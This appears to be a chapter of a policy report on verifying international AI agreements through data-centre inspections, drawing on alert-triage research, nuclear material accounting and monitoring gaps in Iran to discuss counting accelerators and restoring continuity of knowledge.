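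Ranking lets a small team start with the most suspicious alarms. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) used eight sets of computer-security alerts to test five simple signs of a real attack: the severity that the rule's author assigned, many alerts close together, many different types of alert close together, rare types, and irregular timing. They scored each ranking by the chance that a randomly chosen real alert would come above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for a random order. A weighted mix of all five signs averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. In one set, with 44 real alerts among 9,186, the top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of the real alerts. Ranking by severity would have put about 29 in the top tenth.

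These results are encouraging but hard to apply to accelerators. Seven of the eight sets came from test networks with simulated users, and Uetz and colleagues did not measure whether analysts became less tired. A burst of different alerts on one machine suggests an intruder on a computer network, but among accelerators in a data centre it could just as well mean a failed pump or power supply, so the ranking might put innocent faults above tampering. An inspectorate would have to test any ranking on its own records, with staged tampering standing in for real cases.

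Even a good ranking encourages staff to ignore the bottom of the list. If the team at the example site investigated only the top tenth, it would handle 37 alarms in 146 person-days and learn nothing about the other 328. Investigating a random 20 of those as well would take another 80 person-days and give some warning if the ranking were wrong.

There is much less evidence for rotating staff between alarm work and other duties. In Crowley's survey, 11% of respondents called regular changes of role the most effective way to keep employees, compared with 26% for meaningful work and 24% for career progression. Those figures are about retention, not whether staff notice more. Rotation also makes it harder to build local knowledge, which analysts needed in *It Is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a fourteen-month field study of a university SOC. They had to combine formal procedures with an understanding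 of the organisation's systems, users and recurring alerts. An inspector who moved to a new site every six months would keep losing that understanding, so it seems sensible to rotate one member of each pair at a time.

### Seeded test alarms

An inspectorate can add simulated cases of tampering to its staff's workload and count how many they find. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of ordinary bags. For governed accelerators, managers could place a board prepared with signs of tampering among those due for examination, or add an invented alarm with a complete set of sensor readings.

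The main limit is the number of tests. If inspectors found all 12 seeded cases in a year, their true miss rate could still be as high as 22% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). With 50 cases that figure falls to about 6%, but the tests take 200 person-days, or another full-time post. Inspectors who suspect a test might also dismiss a real case as one. The operator, meanwhile, could be accused on the basis of evidence that the inspectorate had made up. To prevent this, the managers could lodge a sealed description of every test with an outside party before it starts, and open it before any finding leaves the inspectorate.

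### Triage rules that close a class of alarms

Automated triage closes some alarms before any person sees them. It could save the most work, but it also has the most serious risk, because a mistaken rule misses every case of the same type rather than the single case a mistaken inspector would miss. To measure what happens to such rules over time, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran searched nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks on computers, for exclusions, which are conditions that stop a rule from raising an alert in a particular harmless situation.

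Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years, and three-quarters of the removals came within the first year. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because people review a rule when it raises too many alerts, and an exclusion stops those alerts. They found no sign that maintainers removed exclusions sooner from rules that were the only ones covering a given type of attack, but that group had only 71 exclusions, too few to rule out a modest difference.

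The study is a preprint, and one author did all the hand-checking of the method that identified exclusions. It covers a shared library rather than any particular SOC's settings. But it records what maintainers did over nine years, so it is better evidence about triage rules than any of the surveys.

Suppose the example site adopted a rule that closed any heat alarm if neighbouring equipment had also warmed up, and that this applied to 146 of the 365 false alarms a year. The rule would save 584 person-days, or nearly three posts. But if neighbouring equipment also warmed up during tampering at a cheating site, the rule could close all 45 real alarms too. Inspecting a random tenth of the closed alarms would take about 58 person-days a year and would have a 99% chance of including at least one of the 45. If only one chip had been tampered with, the chance of catching it would be only 10%. An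 inspectorate protecting model weights should therefore close alarms by rule only after the chip has passed a remote check, or not at all.

Each rule should also expire after a set period, such as a year, so that the alarms come back unless somebody reviews the audit results and renews the rule. A firmware update or a new generation of accelerator should end the rule early.

Software that learns from past decisions has the same weakness, but it is harder to see. *CORTEX* describes a system that imitates analysts' actions to close harmless alerts and pass on critical ones, with a reported low rate of misses. Such a system would also learn the analysts' mistakes, and at a site where nobody has ever found tampering, every example it learned from would be innocent. In practice, people seem to use language models more cautiously. *REFINE* (2026) cites research by Singh and colleagues, who found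 that analysts mainly ask the models for help in understanding an alert and seldom for the decision itself. Crowley found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow, and he warns of confident, well-formatted output that nobody has the expertise to challenge. Using language models to summarise logs and repair tickets for an inspector, who then decides, looks safer.

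### Do frequent alarms keep staff practised?

Some false alarms may be useful. A team that visits the example site every day gets to know the equipment, the technicians and the usual faults, and notices when something is out of place. If the false-alarm rate were 100 times lower, there would be fewer than four alarms a year. Inspectors would forget procedures between visits, and a finance ministry would question the cost of employing them.

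Skills do need exercise, but practice on false alarms is mostly practice in finding nothing. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which volunteers looked for target objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. The second group had plenty of practice at searching but few targets to find. Real tampering would be far rarer than one case in 100.

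Seeded cases supply targets with much less work, since 50 of them take 200 person-days, compared with 1,460 for the 365 false alarms. Routine visits can keep inspectors familiar with the site, as they do in nuclear safeguards. Unlike drills, false alarms reveal previously unseen innocent faults in a new type of accelerator. That is a good reason to investigate them thoroughly in a site's first year and to record the causes, but not to keep a sensor that raises more of them than necessary.

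## When the books do not balance: missing chips and material unaccounted for

To find out whether any accelerators have left a site, an inspectorate has to count them and compare the count with the operator's records. With 100,000 chips the two will rarely match, because people mistype serial numbers and forget to log repairs, so the inspectorate needs a way to judge whether a gap is innocent. Nuclear inspectors have done this for decades, using one version of their method for liquids and powders and a very different one for countable objects. Both versions are useful for AI chips.

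### The material balance

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between the recorded stock and the measured stock. The IAEA (2022) gives the formula in its *Safeguards Glossary*:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the stock that staff measure at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,950 kg. Its books then show 250 kg. If staff measure only 240 kg, MUF is 10 kg.

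The plant in this example is a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates the plutonium. It handles plutonium in bulk, as liquid and powder, so staff must weigh, sample and analyse it, and each step adds some error. Some plutonium also sticks to pipes or leaves in waste that is hard to measure. MUF there therefore varies around zero even when nothing has gone missing. In a store of countable items, such as complete fuel assemblies, MUF should be exactly zero. The IAEA treats any other figure in such a store as a sign of a problem to investigate, such as an accounting mistake.

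At a bulk plant, measurement errors alone can produce a MUF. Staff use sigma MUF, the standard deviation of those errors, to judge how large that MUF could be. If the errors are independent, they calculate it by squaring the uncertainty of each of the four terms, adding the squares and taking the square root. With an uncertainty of 60 kg on the plutonium received, 50 kg on the plutonium shipped and 15 kg on each of the two stocktakes, sigma MUF is about 81 kg. The formula needs care because some errors are systematic. Repeated weighing averages out random errors, but it doesn't correct scales that always read 0.5% high.

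### How large a loss has to be

An inspectorate that accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm sets its alarm threshold at a MUF of 1.645 sigma, because random error alone exceeds that value 5% of the time. A true loss of 1.645 sigma would go undetected half the time, because measurement error would push the observed MUF below the threshold. For a 95% chance of detection, the true loss must be another 1.645 sigma above the threshold, or 3.29 sigma in total.

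The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its balance. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, the standard deviation of material unaccounted for (sigma MUF) is then 80 kg, and the smallest loss inspectors would catch with 95% probability is 3.29 × 80, or about 263 kg. The agency's significant quantity of plutonium, roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, is 8 kg, so a yearly balance at this plant could miss enough plutonium for more than 30 bombs. If exactly 8 kg disappeared, the chance of an alarm would rise only from the 5% false-alarm rate to about 6%. Catching that loss with 95% probability would require a sigma of 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the year's plutonium.

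Accepting more false alarms doesn't reduce the detectable loss by much. Lyman (2005), a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, writes in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that the IAEA's advisory group set the 5% guideline for false alarms in the 1970s. Lyman argues that people put up with more false alarms at airports after the attacks of September 2001 and should do so for plutonium too. But raising the false-alarm probability from 5% to 20% would reduce the detectable loss only from 263 to 199 kg. Lowering it to 1%, the figure the IAEA now gives as an example, would raise the detectable loss to 318 kg.

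Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this criticism well known in 1990. Lyman recounts that Miller calculated a detectable loss of 246 kg for the large plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho. That figure implies the plant would handle about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year, slightly less than in the example above. Miller thought that more accurate measurement in the main process, weekly balances and better measurement of waste would help. Fifteen years later, Lyman found little progress, partly because the expected uncertainty was still 1%.

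James Lovett, a former IAEA official, was more hopeful about the technology in a March 1990 talk printed in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1990). He thought that the safeguards then used at reprocessing plants were not effective but could be, and that the remaining obstacles were mostly political. An uncertainty of 0.3% seemed attainable to him, which would cut the detectable loss to about 75 kg with one balance a year. Plants could also estimate their stock every few days from the volume and concentration of liquid in their storage tanks. With such frequent balances, less plutonium passes through the plant between them, so the errors are smaller. Lovett cited an estimate that this method could reveal a loss of 18 kg within a week, or 24 kg over a year, even with 1% uncertainty.

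Lovett's account also weakens one of Lyman's arguments. Lovett says that in the mid-1980s the IAEA chose not to tighten its detection goal as measurements improved, because it did not want to penalise operators for measuring well. A standard that stays at 1% is therefore weak evidence that measurements have not improved. Frequent balances, however, would produce more false alarms: fifty a year, each with a 5% false-alarm probability, would produce two or three. Statisticians can test the running total instead, but Lovett warned that the favoured test may be too sensitive. According to the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014), the agency still couldn't confidently detect the loss of many bombs' worth of material from fuel plants in time. The group was campaigning against the spread of such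 plants.

### The shortfall at Tokai

Japan began reprocessing fuel at Tokai in 1977. According to Lyman, it admitted in January 2003 that over the plant's lifetime it had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the arriving fuel should have contained. That is about 25 significant quantities, and nearly 3% of the plutonium that had passed through the plant. Accountants call this a shipper-receiver difference, the gap between the quantity the sender states and the quantity the recipient measures. At Tokai, the sender's figure was an estimate of what the spent fuel contained.

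A few months later Japan accounted for 147 of the 206 kg. It said that 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed into americium, and 12 kg was still in the metal tubes that had held the fuel. The other 59 kg remained unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, since plutonium in waste and used tubes is hard to measure.

Whether 59 kg is suspicious depends on the kind of measurement errors the plant made. It had handled roughly 7,000 kg. If its measurements were wrong by 1% in the same direction every year, an honest plant could easily end up 70 kg short. If the 1% errors were random from year to year, they would partly cancel out over 25 years. The standard deviation of the total would then be about 14 kg, and 59 kg would be more than four times that. A single year's balance can't show which case applies, but a long run of balances can at least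 show whether the gaps are mostly in the same direction.

At a neighbouring plant that made plutonium fuel, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 the MUF had grown to about 69 kg. Instruments that measured the powder in place were uncertain by about 15%, or 10 kg, so the IAEA couldn't rule out the loss of a significant quantity. It wanted the operator to cut open the sealed cabinets and collect the powder. The operator resisted until an American campaign group made the dispute public, then spent $100 million on clearing out and replacing the cabinets. In November 1996 the operator reported a MUF of less than 10 kg, which largely confirmed the innocent explanation more than two years after the public learned of the gap.

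### The leak at THORP

At Britain's Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), at Sellafield in north-west England, the material balance was the only check that revealed a real loss, and staff explained the result away. A pipe feeding one of the tanks used to measure incoming material broke, probably through metal fatigue, as the hanging tank swayed. The leak began before 28 August 2004, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*. It worsened in January 2005, when the pipe severed, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*.

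By the time staff found the leak, 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel had run onto the floor of a sealed cell. Engineering X's case study *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* reports that the liquid contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, and that the plutonium amounted to 20 significant quantities. Lyman's earlier figures were 19 tonnes and 190 kg. The liquid all stayed inside the cell, staff later recovered it, and nobody was hurt.

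The books showed a gap long before that. In July and August 2004, the shipper-receiver difference was slightly outside the normal range, but safeguards staff were not concerned, according to a US Department of Energy bulletin. Modern Power Systems gives the figure as 0.59% against a margin of ±0.45%. In March 2005 the difference reached 3%. An independent check confirmed the number, but staff put it down to the complexity of that batch of fuel and kept working. The difference was 3.9% on 13 April and 9% the next day. On 18 April staff calculated that liquid had been escaping over three batches, and they shut the plant.

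The 2004 reading was hard to judge. If ±0.45% was a margin of two standard deviations, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.59% or more in about one batch in 100. But a 3% gap would be more than 13 standard deviations, too large for ordinary measurement error, so only a blunder or a loss could explain it. Staff assumed a blunder without finding one.

Other measurements could have shown whether there was a leak. The Department of Energy lists uranium in samples from the sump (the drain at the bottom of the cell) and erratic readings from the sump's level gauge. The gauge had stuck, and when staff reset it, the reading jumped from 0.2 to 1.8 metres, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)* notes that the plant's safety case had assumed staff would detect a leak within a few days.

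In February 2005, while the liquid was still leaking, an annual audit put Sellafield's plutonium MUF at 29.6 kg. According to Lyman, the operator replied that the figure did not mean that any material had left its plants, and called THORP's statistical controls the most advanced in the world. No material had in fact left, though the audit probably covered a period before the leak. European inspectors also had access to the plant's data, but Lyman found no sign that they noticed the loss any sooner than the operator did.

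### Counting chips

Accelerators have serial numbers and can be counted one by one, whereas nuclear material handled in bulk can evaporate or stick to pipes. The IAEA applies its statistical test of material unaccounted for (MUF) only to plants that handle such material, and an inspectorate counting chips could likewise do without a threshold. If the books list seven more accelerators than inspectors find, the inspectors would have to trace a mistake or look for seven missing chips.

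The total alone is a poor guide because errors can cancel. If one chip leaves without a record and another arrives without one, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero. Inspectors therefore have to match serial numbers to identify recorded chips that are missing and chips on site that were never recorded.

Suppose the example site opened the year with 100,000 accelerators, added 1,200 and removed 1,150. Its books list 100,050, but inspectors count 100,038, so MUF is 12. Comparing serial numbers shows that 20 chips in the books are missing and eight chips on site are not in the books. The table gives an invented but plausible breakdown.

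| Cause | Missing | Unexpected | Record that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread serial numbers | 5 | 5 | A second reading, or the number that the chip reports to its server |
| Warranty swaps that nobody logged | 3 | 3 | The maker's returns file and the courier's receipts |
| Boards sent for repair before the count but logged after it | 6 | 0 | A shipping note with a date before the count |
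| Spares in a store room that the counters missed | 4 | 0 | The boards themselves |
| Board stripped to repair another | 1 | 0 | A workshop ticket and the stripped board |
| Not explained | 1 | 0 | None yet |
| Total | 20 | 8 | |

**Warranty swaps.** When a board fails under warranty, the operator usually sends it back and receives a different one. At Delta's replacement rates, the example site would swap one or two boards a day. If each spent a month in transit or with the maker, 30 to 70 boards would be off site at any time for innocent reasons. If staff failed to log one swap in 50, the stocktake would find between seven and 16 unlogged swaps a year. The inspectorate can check these against the maker's and courier's own records of each return, without relying on the operator. The maker should also report what it did with the old board, because it may repair the board and send it to another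 customer, where it would appear as an unexpected chip.

A spare accelerator may sit on a shelf, in a technician's trolley or in a powered server waiting for another to fail. If someone moves it during the count, inspectors can count it twice or miss it. Stopping all movements on the day of the count prevents most of these errors. If an operator has several sites, inspectors can do the counts at all of them on the same day, as the IAEA sometimes does at linked nuclear plants.

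**Misread serial numbers.** If people misread one label in 1,000, a full stocktake of 100,000 labels would produce 100 false mismatches, each with a missing number and an unexpected one. Two independent readings would reduce that to almost none. A server can also have separate serial numbers for the chip, the module it sits on, the baseboard that holds eight modules, and the server itself. If a clerk records the module's number on arrival and the baseboard's number a year later, the entries won't match even though both were copied correctly. The operator can avoid this by recording all the numbers together when the equipment arrives.

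**Rebuilt boards.** A workshop may use parts from two dead boards to make one that works. The books then show two accelerators where there is now only one and a pile of parts. The simplest rule is that an accelerator's identity follows its processor, which does the computing and holds the signing key. The stripped board stays on the books until an inspector has seen it or witnessed its destruction. Otherwise, a workshop could explain any missing chip as "used for spare parts".

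### Records that make a gap traceable

A useful repair record lists the serial numbers of the removed and installed boards, the time, the technician, the fault code and where the old board went. Two rules from nuclear accounting are also worth copying. Under the IAEA's definition, a correction must identify the entry it changes, so an inspector can see both the mistake and the correction. When an operator moves material from one recorded batch to another, it should report the decrease and the matching increase at the same time. If chip records followed this rule, a chip moved between racks would never be missing from both racks' records.

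Nuclear inspectors also compare accounting records with operating records, which staff keep for other reasons. Inspectors can use an operator's driver logs the same way for chips. If a missing accelerator last appeared in the logs on 3 March with a string of memory errors, and a repair ticket followed the next day, an unlogged replacement is likely. If it ran normally until it vanished, the disappearance needs more explanation. The logs also narrow the period inspectors must investigate from a year to a day. If a camera in the store room failed during that time, inspectors may need to recount the room before relying on its records.

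An inspectorate needn't read every label at every visit. The IAEA calculates the number of items to check as N × (1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number in stock, D is the number of missing items that inspectors want to be able to detect, and β is the chance they will accept of finding none of them. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, β is 0.05. At the example site:

| Chips missing | Serial numbers to check |
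|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 2,952 |
| 10 | about 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

Checking a sample of 300 chips takes little work, but one missing chip in it would suggest, very roughly, 330 missing across the whole site. A misread label would produce the same estimate, so inspectors should reread the label and check the repair records before drawing any conclusion about the other 99,700 chips.

The unexplained chip in the example is harder. One accelerator can't train a large model, and no state or regulator appears to have set a significant quantity for AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* limits its scope to the use of thousands of chips for several months, which gives a sense of scale. If the threshold were 1,000 chips, an operator that lost one a year would be far below it, but 50 sites that each lost 20 a year would reach it in the first year. The inspectorate should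 therefore trace each gap separately and add up those it can't explain across sites and years. The IAEA keeps a similar running total, called cumulative MUF, for each accounting area.

### When computation is the stock

Counting chips doesn't show what they did. To check this, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes "compute accounting", in which inspectors verify the work an operator declares and then test whether it adds up to the site's total computation. They would estimate that total with power meters and other sensors. The difference between measured and declared use is a kind of material unaccounted for (MUF), and measurement error means it will never be exactly zero.

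The arithmetic is the same as for the reprocessing plant. If the standard deviation of the estimate is 1% of the site's total, undeclared work has to take up 3.29% of that total before inspectors would catch it with 95% probability at a 5% false-alarm rate. That is the full-time output of about 3,300 accelerators at the example site. At 3% uncertainty, it would be nearly 9,900. To detect the work of 1,000 accelerators, the uncertainty would have to be about 0.3%. Nobody has yet shown how accurate such an estimate can be. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists predicting the power that a given workload should draw as an open problem.

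Some of the gap will come from work that an honest operator did but didn't think to declare. When a training run crashes, the operator restarts it from the last saved copy and repeats the work done since. Meta's Llama 3 cluster had 7.8 interruptions a day. If each one made the run repeat five minutes of work, that would be 39 minutes a day, or 2.7% of the total, which is more than twice the 1% standard deviation. Like the powder in the equipment at Tokai, this repeated work is real but missing from the books. The operator can close most of this gap by declaring its restarts, and inspectors can check the claim against the scheduler's log of failed jobs.

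Frequent balances would reduce random errors but not a systematic one. If a power meter read 1% high, every month's balance would overstate the site's work by the equivalent of 1,000 accelerators, and after a year the running total would look like a large, steady violation. Nuclear laboratories estimate such errors by measuring samples whose true values they already know, called standards. An inspectorate could run a job of known size on part of the site each month, compare the meter reading with the expected one, and correct the balance before asking the operator to explain any remaining discrepancy.

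## Restoring assurance after a camera or seal fails

A stocktake shows what was at a site on the day of the count. To rely on it for the rest of the year, inspectors need to know that nobody has since added, removed or altered anything. The IAEA uses the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record, from seals, cameras or the inspectors' own presence, that an item hasn't changed since they last verified it. When a camera stops recording or a seal breaks, the record has a gap, and inspectors have to decide how far they can still trust the count.

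### How the IAEA treats a failed device

The IAEA's 2022 glossary has three terms for such problems. A safeguards implementation issue is anything inspectors find that needs clarification or follow-up. A discrepancy is an inconsistency within the operator's records, between those records and the state's reports, or between the records and what inspectors observe or seals and cameras show. If nobody can explain it, the IAEA may conclude that material is "unaccountably missing". An anomaly is an unusual observable condition that might result from diversion or misuse, or an issue that restricts the agency's ability to reach a conclusion about the state.

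Under these definitions, a mismatched serial number is a discrepancy and a deliberately cut seal is a possible anomaly. A failed camera is at first an implementation issue, but it can become a possible anomaly, whatever the cause, depending on how much it hampers the agency's ability to reach a conclusion. The IAEA's examples of anomalies include tampering with its equipment, refusal of access, and failure to reach a safeguards objective "regardless of the reason", so a flood could cause an anomaly.

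If somebody breaks a seal by accident or in an emergency, the IAEA expects to hear about it by the fastest available means. The state must also send a special report if seals or cameras unexpectedly change from the agreed arrangement. According to the glossary, a fault in either doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has removed material, but only verifying the material itself can settle the question.

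How much inspectors have to verify depends partly on the device. The IAEA's active seals use a battery-powered circuit to log every opening and closing, so after an unplanned opening, the period in doubt has a known start and end. A passive seal has no log, so the period in doubt goes back to the last visit. Inspectors also have to examine the container and how the seal was attached, because an intact seal doesn't rule out tampering if the container is damaged.

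Cameras and other equipment can regularly send data on their own condition, which lets the IAEA learn of a failure early enough to act. Without such data, the IAEA may not discover an outage until somebody collects the recording. A recording can also be inconclusive, for example if the lights were off or scaffolding blocked the view, and an inspectorate would have to treat those hours as a gap too. If somebody has compromised a security-critical part of the equipment, the IAEA can't authenticate the data and doesn't base conclusions on them, even if the pictures are clear.

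### Two devices on the same items

Where nuclear material is hard to re-verify, the IAEA normally applies two containment or surveillance measures, such as a seal and a camera. If one fails and the other holds, the record continues and inspectors have less to re-verify. As with tamper sensors, this works only if the two fail for different reasons. A camera and an electronic seal that report through the same network can both stop reporting in one outage, whereas a camera and a metal seal share almost no causes of failure.

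Suppose the example site has 1,400 sealed racks of 72 accelerators and 40 cameras, each covering 35 racks, and that each camera works 99% of the time. The 99% is an assumption, which an inspectorate should replace with a figure from its own maintenance records. Each camera would be out for about 88 hours a year. If a typical outage lasted 40 hours, the site would have about 88 outages a year, or one every four days.

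After each outage, inspectors could check 35 rack seals in a few hours. Without seals, they would have to read 2,520 serial numbers, which would take 42 hours at one a minute. Over a year, recounting after camera faults would take more than two full-time posts. If inspectors wrongly doubted one seal in 1,000, they would still have to verify about three racks again each year, containing 216 accelerators.

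### From checking logs to a new baseline

The glossary's principle that verification has the last word suggests a sequence of remedies, from cheap to expensive.

| Remedy | What inspectors do | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Review of other records | Compare the second device, door logs, operating records and repair tickets for the missing hours | A record that the operator could not have changed covers the whole gap |
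| Recount | Identify every item again | The only plausible change is the removal or exchange of whole items |
| Remeasurement | Measure a random sample of items again | Someone could have altered items and left them in place |
| New baseline | Count everything, measure a larger sample, fit new seals and start a new record | Nothing links the old record to the present stock |

The right remedy depends on how long the gap lasted and what someone could have done during it. For nuclear material, the IAEA estimates conversion times, the time needed to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, 1 to 3 weeks for pure compounds such as oxides, 1 to 3 months for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA assumes that the state has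 already built and tested the necessary plants, and it excludes the time for transport and final assembly.

A ten-day gap at a store of plutonium metal is thus as long as the conversion, while the same gap at a pond of used fuel leaves inspectors weeks to find out whether anything is missing. Somebody could have removed an item from either place in much less than ten days, so both need a recount, but the recount of the plutonium is far more urgent.

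A stolen accelerator needs no conversion and works as soon as somebody installs it. Even so, an inspectorate looking for secret training runs could usually take a week or two over a recount, as with the delays after an alarm. If the concern is theft of model weights, a recount may show that every accelerator is still in place, but neither it nor the other three remedies can show that nobody copied the data unless another record covers the hours when the camera or seal wasn't working.

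### Iran's monitoring gaps, 2021 to 2026

In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring it had accepted under its 2015 nuclear deal with six other powers. It agreed to keep the IAEA's cameras and instruments running but to hand over the data at an unspecified later date, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021). A late recording can still close a gap if it is complete and authentic. But the arrangement ended on 24 June, after which inspectors couldn't service the equipment or replace its storage media. If no technician is allowed in, a camera eventually fills its memory and stops recording, as a broken one does.

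One day before the arrangement ended, apparent sabotage hit a workshop at Karaj that made parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel, removed the IAEA's four cameras, and did not let the agency examine them until 4 September, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. Inspectors found one destroyed, another severely damaged and two apparently intact. Bloomberg (2021), which saw the agency's report, wrote that the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing from the remnants.

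An unnamed Iranian official said that the attack had destroyed the storage device, according to Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA’s Account of Camera Memory at Iran’s Nuclear Site*. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, doubted that it had simply vanished. The IAEA (2021) reported in November that the remnants did not include even fragments of the device. An explosion can destroy a memory card, and Iran had kept the debris for ten weeks before inspectors saw it, so the absence of fragments fits concealment, careless clearing-up or complete destruction. Inspectors who arrived within a day or two would have had a much better chance of telling these apart.

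Iran and the IAEA agreed on 12 September that inspectors could service the equipment and that the storage media would stay in Iran under both sides' seals. The IAEA (2021) insisted that the agreement covered Karaj and that it needed new cameras there before the workshop began making parts again. Iran replied in October that it had no legal obligation to allow this and was investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*. Grossi rejected the suggestion that they had, and offered to let Iranian officials examine the cameras with inspectors present. In December, the IAEA (2021) reported an agreement to reinstall cameras by the end of the month and to give Iran's security and judicial officials a sample camera to study beforehand.

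The new cameras did not restore the record. Iran later moved the Karaj machines to its enrichment site at Natanz, where they stood idle under IAEA seal, according to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation. But Iran's envoy said that the agency would not get the recordings until the nuclear deal resumed. Without them, the agency couldn't confirm whether another workshop, in Isfahan, had started production. The IAEA (2022) reported that it could service its equipment every three months, that the data stayed under seal in Iran, and that it had permanently lost some data because of the Karaj incident.

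Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began and soon withdrew all its inspectors for their safety. In July, an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency. Iran agreed to new inspection procedures in Cairo in September but cancelled them in November. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (4 June 2026) reported that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge over all previously declared nuclear material at the damaged sites.

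The material included an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60%, that is about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, or more than ten times the 25 kg that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. The uranium was a pure compound, which has an estimated conversion time to bomb components of one to three weeks, and by then inspectors had not seen it for almost a year. In February 2026, satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but they could not show what the vehicles carried. The IAEA asked to go in, and Iran answered that the tunnels had come under illegal attack.

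The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Since then, IAEA inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September. The agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. In its latest report, dated 13 November, the agency again said it couldn't verify that Iran had not diverted declared material, and it urged "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant in Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In June, the agency didn't know exactly where that plant was.

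Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry also complained that the IAEA had acknowledged the disruption from the attacks without naming them as the principal cause.

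### Faults, sabotage, war damage and refusal

All four causes leave the same hole in the record, but they leave different evidence and need different remedies.

| Cause | Example | Evidence of the cause | What ends the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | A recorder or battery fails | The failed part, and earlier data on the device's condition | A replacement, and a recount if no other record covers the gap |
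| Sabotage | Karaj in June 2021, by Iran's account | Damage to the surroundings as well as the camera, and the camera's remains | Prompt access to the remains, a new camera and a recount |
| War damage | The enrichment plants attacked in June 2025 | Satellite images and the attackers' own statements | Safe access and a new measurement of the material |
| Refusal of access | Unserviced equipment in summer 2021 | Letters, and the dates of refused requests | A decision by the state, followed by a new baseline if the gap was long |

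A gap in monitoring can have several causes, one after another. Sabotage may explain why the destroyed Karaj camera left no pictures, but not why the workshop still had no cameras in November. An inspectorate should therefore record the cause and dates of each part of a gap separately. Otherwise, an operator could blame an attack for months of missing records when it caused only the first few weeks.

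The same approach helps with the dispute over 2026. The IAEA confirmed that the June 2025 attacks had not affected 13 of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities. In the months covered by its June 2026 report, inspectors reached only three of those 13, all reactor units at Bushehr. War damage from 2025 can't explain why they didn't reach the other ten. Iran's fear of further attacks is a better explanation, since a second round did come. But danger alone doesn't make inspection impossible, because inspectors worked at Bushehr in June 2026 after Iran had reported attacks on the site in March and April.

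The remedies also depend on what inspectors knew before the gap. For Iran's enriched uranium, they have a figure from June 2025, nearly all of it verified, which they can compare with a new measurement if Iran lets them in. Since February 2021 they have had no access to the workshops that make, assemble and test centrifuges, so they could count the centrifuges Iran presents but would have no reliable total to compare the count with. If inspectors did not verify a data centre's stock of accelerators before it opened, they would be in the same position after the first camera failure.

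### A 40-hour outage in a data hall

Suppose a hall at the example site has 140 sealed racks, which hold 10,080 accelerators. One of its four cameras, which watches an aisle of 35 racks, stops at 6 p.m. on Friday and works again at 10 a.m. on Sunday. If another camera shows the hall's only door, and nobody was inside at the start or came in during those 40 hours, inspectors need to do little more than look at the aisle. Door records and hourly signed "all OK" messages can also help, though the operator's own logs deserve less weight. If all 72 accelerators in a rack sent every message, probably nobody took out its boards, but somebody could have interfered with the rack in other ways.

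If somebody did enter, inspectors check the 35 rack seals and recount the accelerators in any rack where a seal is broken or doubtful. An aisle camera protects the racks in its aisle, but an exit camera protects everything that might leave. If the exit camera had failed, inspectors would therefore need to check the seals on all 140 racks and count the loose spares, preferably on the same day. They could also have every accelerator in the hall sign a new message, which takes minutes and shows whether the right keys are still there.

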